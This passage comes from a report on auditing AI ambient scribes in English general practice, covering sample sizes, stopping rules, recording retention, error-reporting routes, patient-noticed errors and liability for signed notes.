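The practice should report the two samples separately. Suppose 6 of 60 random notes (10%) and 12 of 40 notes from risky visits (30%) lack a critical fact. The combined rate is 18%, which is too high for the practice's usual work and too low for its risky visits.

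If each consultation takes 15 minutes to review, 100 consultations take 25 hours per reviewer. A group of ten practices could contribute ten consultations each, but the combined result might hide a bad template at one practice. Software that looks for missing facts can suggest extra notes to review, but it misses too many omissions to replace the random sample.

A practice that can't spare the time could have GPs assess their own drafts, as in Taylor's pilot, where the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. This would show which kinds of omission GPs notice, but it would miss omitted details that the GP had also forgotten.

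### How many notes to check

Chance makes small audits unreliable. For a reasonably large sample, this formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of notes with an omission and *n* is the number of notes. Taylor's physicians found omissions in 64 of 356 drafts, so *p* is 0.18 and the interval is 0.18 ± 0.04, or roughly 14% to 22%. If a practice found omissions in 7 of 40 notes, nearly the same share, a method better suited to small samples would give an interval of about 9% to 32%. Neither interval accounts for omissions that the reviewers missed.

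An audit of 100 notes that finds no critical omissions can't rule out a true rate of about 3%. If 3% of all notes had a critical omission, the chance of seeing none in 100 notes would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of notes gives a quick estimate of the rate that such an audit can't rule out, which is about 10% for 30 notes and about 1% for 300.

Comparing two products takes more notes. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 20%, a practice needs this many notes per product:

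(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

About 200 notes per product is a sensible minimum for an audit. If the practice uses different consultations to compare a product before and after an update, it needs about 200 notes each time. With only 50 before and 50 after, it would miss a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20% about seven times in ten. Rerunning the saved test recordings is usually a more efficient way to check an update.

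#### Setting the stopping rule

No published standard gives an acceptable rate of critical omissions, so the practice has to choose one. It might decide to pause the scribe if 6 or more of 100 randomly chosen signed notes lack a critical fact. The rule would work like this:

| True share of signed notes with a critical omission | Chance that the audit triggers a pause |
|---|---|
| 2% | Under 2% |
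| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 94% |

This rule would rarely stop a scribe with a true rate of 2% and would usually stop one with a rate of 10%. A practice that considers 5% unacceptable needs to set a lower threshold or audit more notes.

Some results should trigger action whatever the total. If three notes from the same template lack the diagnosis, the practice can withdraw that template the same day. If the omissions cluster in telephone calls, GPs can type those notes until the supplier fixes the problem. GPs need to be able to type notes anyway, because patients can refuse the scribe.

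### Keeping recordings long enough

An audit needs recordings that a practice would otherwise delete. According to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, a practice can delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. An audit fits that exception, but the guidance doesn't say how long the practice may keep them.

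A practice that keeps recordings for an audit has to tell patients. In NHS England's suggested script, the clinician tells the patient that "the recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". The practice has to change that sentence, and could use "We keep some recordings for four weeks to check that our notes are complete." The privacy notice and the data protection impact assessment, a formal review of privacy risks, should match the new wording.

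NHS England's guidance for information governance staff sets out other duties that come with keeping audio. Patients can ask for copies of recordings and transcripts, and the practice must be able to provide them within a month and pause deletion when a request arrives. If a retained transcript contains a known mistake, the practice must make sure nobody relies on it. The guidance covers individual care, not research or training new AI products, so an audit does not justify letting the supplier keep the audio for its own purposes.

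To limit the intrusion, a practice could keep every recording for a week, draw the sample, then automatically delete the rest and keep the sampled recordings until the reviewers finish. GPs should not know in advance which consultations the audit will include, or they may check those drafts more carefully.

Even so, most recordings will have been deleted by the time anyone discovers an omission. If another GP prescribes naproxen for Mr Hall a year later, nobody will be able to replay his remark about ibuprofen. Keeping every recording for years would solve that problem but seriously harm patients' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to save the recording, if it still exists, as soon as anyone reports a possible error.

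### Where to report an error

Besides telling the supplier, practices in England can report errors mainly through their local incident system, the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE) and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for medicines and medical devices. Reports in the local system feed into LFPSE. Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI enabled ambient scribing products* (May 2025), a summary for local GPs, advised using Yellow Card when the output of an AI medical device adversely affects a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

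The July 2026 guidance is unclear about how to report errors by scribes that are not medical devices. The MHRA excludes these products from its guidance and refers users in England to NHS England. NHS England tells organisations to use both Yellow Card and their local systems, but in a sentence that begins "for medical devices". Neither body explains whether the MHRA wants Yellow Card reports about scribes that only summarise, or who would look for patterns across practices if it doesn't. In their joint letter, they ask for "clear and understood" incident reporting but don't answer either question.

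HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports signs that the processes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not mature enough to give confidence that anyone is spotting emerging risks. HSSIB expects to publish results from its hospital investigation in summer 2027.

Tandem Health, a scribe company, argues in a post that a slip the clinician corrects before saving is like a typo, and that Yellow Card reports about trivial errors would bury the serious ones. The company has an interest in fewer reports to the regulator, but its point is sensible for trivial errors. A missing allergy is different even if the GP restores it, because another GP may miss the same kind of omission. Tandem Health itself recommends logging near misses locally.

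For Mr Hall, a practice could use the routes like this:

| What happens | What the practice does |
|---|---|
| The draft omits the hot-water bottle | Nothing |
| The draft omits the ibuprofen reaction, and the GP adds it before signing | Logs a near miss and tells the supplier |
| The GP signs without it, but a pharmacist stops a naproxen prescription | Reports it through the local system and LFPSE, tells the supplier, and sends a Yellow Card report if the scribe is a device |
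| Mr Hall takes naproxen and goes to hospital | Does the same immediately, saves any surviving recording and contacts a defence organisation |

The report should name the scribe, its version and the template. Otherwise the last case will look like an ordinary prescribing error, and people searching for problems with AI scribes won't find it. The practice should also update its hazard log. A practice that doesn't know whether its scribe is a medical device should get a written answer from the supplier before anything goes wrong.

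### What patients notice

Patients can find errors that an audit sample misses, because they can read their own notes and letters. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, investigated AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a YouGov poll of a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults, conducted from 16 to 27 April, and on 44 stories collected through a short survey open to anyone.

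In the poll, 69% said a clear commitment from the professional to check the scribe's output would make them more comfortable. Respondents were evenly split on the NHS rollout, with 38% in favour and 37% against, but strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%). At a routine health check, 48% were comfortable with a scribe, compared with 28% for mental health problems and 23% for domestic abuse. These figures fit the earlier warning that some patients may keep quiet while a scribe is recording.

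Several people told Healthwatch that they had noticed errors their clinician had missed. One, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Another, who has a communication disability, read the AI notes in the NHS App and did not recognise what they had meant to say. But one patient said their clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

The best-known cases come from The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on a Guardian report about Healthwatch's warning. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had demyelination. In another case, a summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

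The two cases show different errors. Losing "null" produced a wrong fact, as did dropping "no" from Mr Hall's answer about his bladder. The missing prescription instruction is a true omission that could leave the patient without medicine. A patient who had forgotten the instruction would see nothing wrong with the summary.

The Next Web also lists a note with an instruction for the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Dawood (2025), a trainee GP in London, had described a matching case a year earlier in *The double-edged sword*, after spotting the invented instruction in a draft from one of their own consultations. Anyone counting cases from news reports should therefore check where each one came from.

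#### What case reports can and can't show

A well-documented case proves that a type of failure can happen and that a clinician can miss it. It can also give auditors something specific to check, such as instructions about repeat prescriptions.

Cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct notes the same scribes produced. The 44 people who sent stories volunteered them, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to respond. Patients may also blame a scribe for a clinician's mistake, or the reverse. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Some had probably seen a clinician who didn't use one, but others may not have been told.

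Cases of scribe errors also don't show that scribes are worse than clinicians, and Healthwatch England considers that question open. Records have gaps even without AI. In an earlier Healthwatch survey about errors in medical records generally, reported by Pharmacy Business, 29% of those who had noticed inaccuracies said a diagnosed condition was missing from their records.

Mr Hall knows more about his reaction to ibuprofen than anyone at the practice. The Next Web calls the patient the person least equipped to know what the note should have said, which is true of a test result but not of a reaction like his. A practice could ask patients in its audit sample to read their notes and answer two questions: "Is anything wrong?" and "Did you tell us anything important that isn't here?" It should also tell every patient whom to contact about an error. Patients have a legal right to ask for corrections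 to incomplete as well as inaccurate records.

### Who is liable for the signed note

The defence organisations, which support doctors facing complaints and claims, agree that the doctor is responsible for the note. Medical Protection tells doctors to make sure notes from transcription software "do not omit potentially relevant information". Pulse's *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, an article paid for by the Medical Defense Society, advises that a GP could be liable for a scribe's errors and warns that errors in an AI-drafted referral letter can affect the hospital's decisions.

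The person responsible for a note isn't necessarily the one who pays if a patient is harmed. Suppose Mr Hall's GP signs a note that leaves out the ibuprofen reaction, and a colleague later prescribes naproxen. Mr Hall might bring a claim over the note, the prescription or both. NHS England describes liability for AI as "largely uncharted", with few court cases to go by. The practice may have a duty of care that it can't hand over to the supplier, although it might be able to sue the supplier afterwards.

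In England, a state scheme run by NHS Resolution covers clinical negligence in NHS general practice for incidents since April 2019. NHS Resolution published guidance on AI and its schemes alongside the National Commission's report in September 2026. SSLMCs, which advises local GPs, says GPs still need separate cover for inquests and for investigations by the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator.

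Tandem Health reports that Medical Protection and the Medical Defence Union both support doctors who use scribes, provided they check, edit and sign off every note. This is a vendor's summary, so a GP should confirm the terms directly with either organisation. Pulse warns that standard indemnity may not fully cover some uses of AI, particularly where a doctor has not met professional or regulatory expectations.

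Local templates complicate liability further. If a practice removes the allergy heading and the scribe then leaves out Mr Hall's reaction, the supplier can argue that the practice caused the omission. NHS England advises settling responsibility for customised templates in the contract. The practice should also keep a dated copy of each template so it can show which version the scribe used for a given note.
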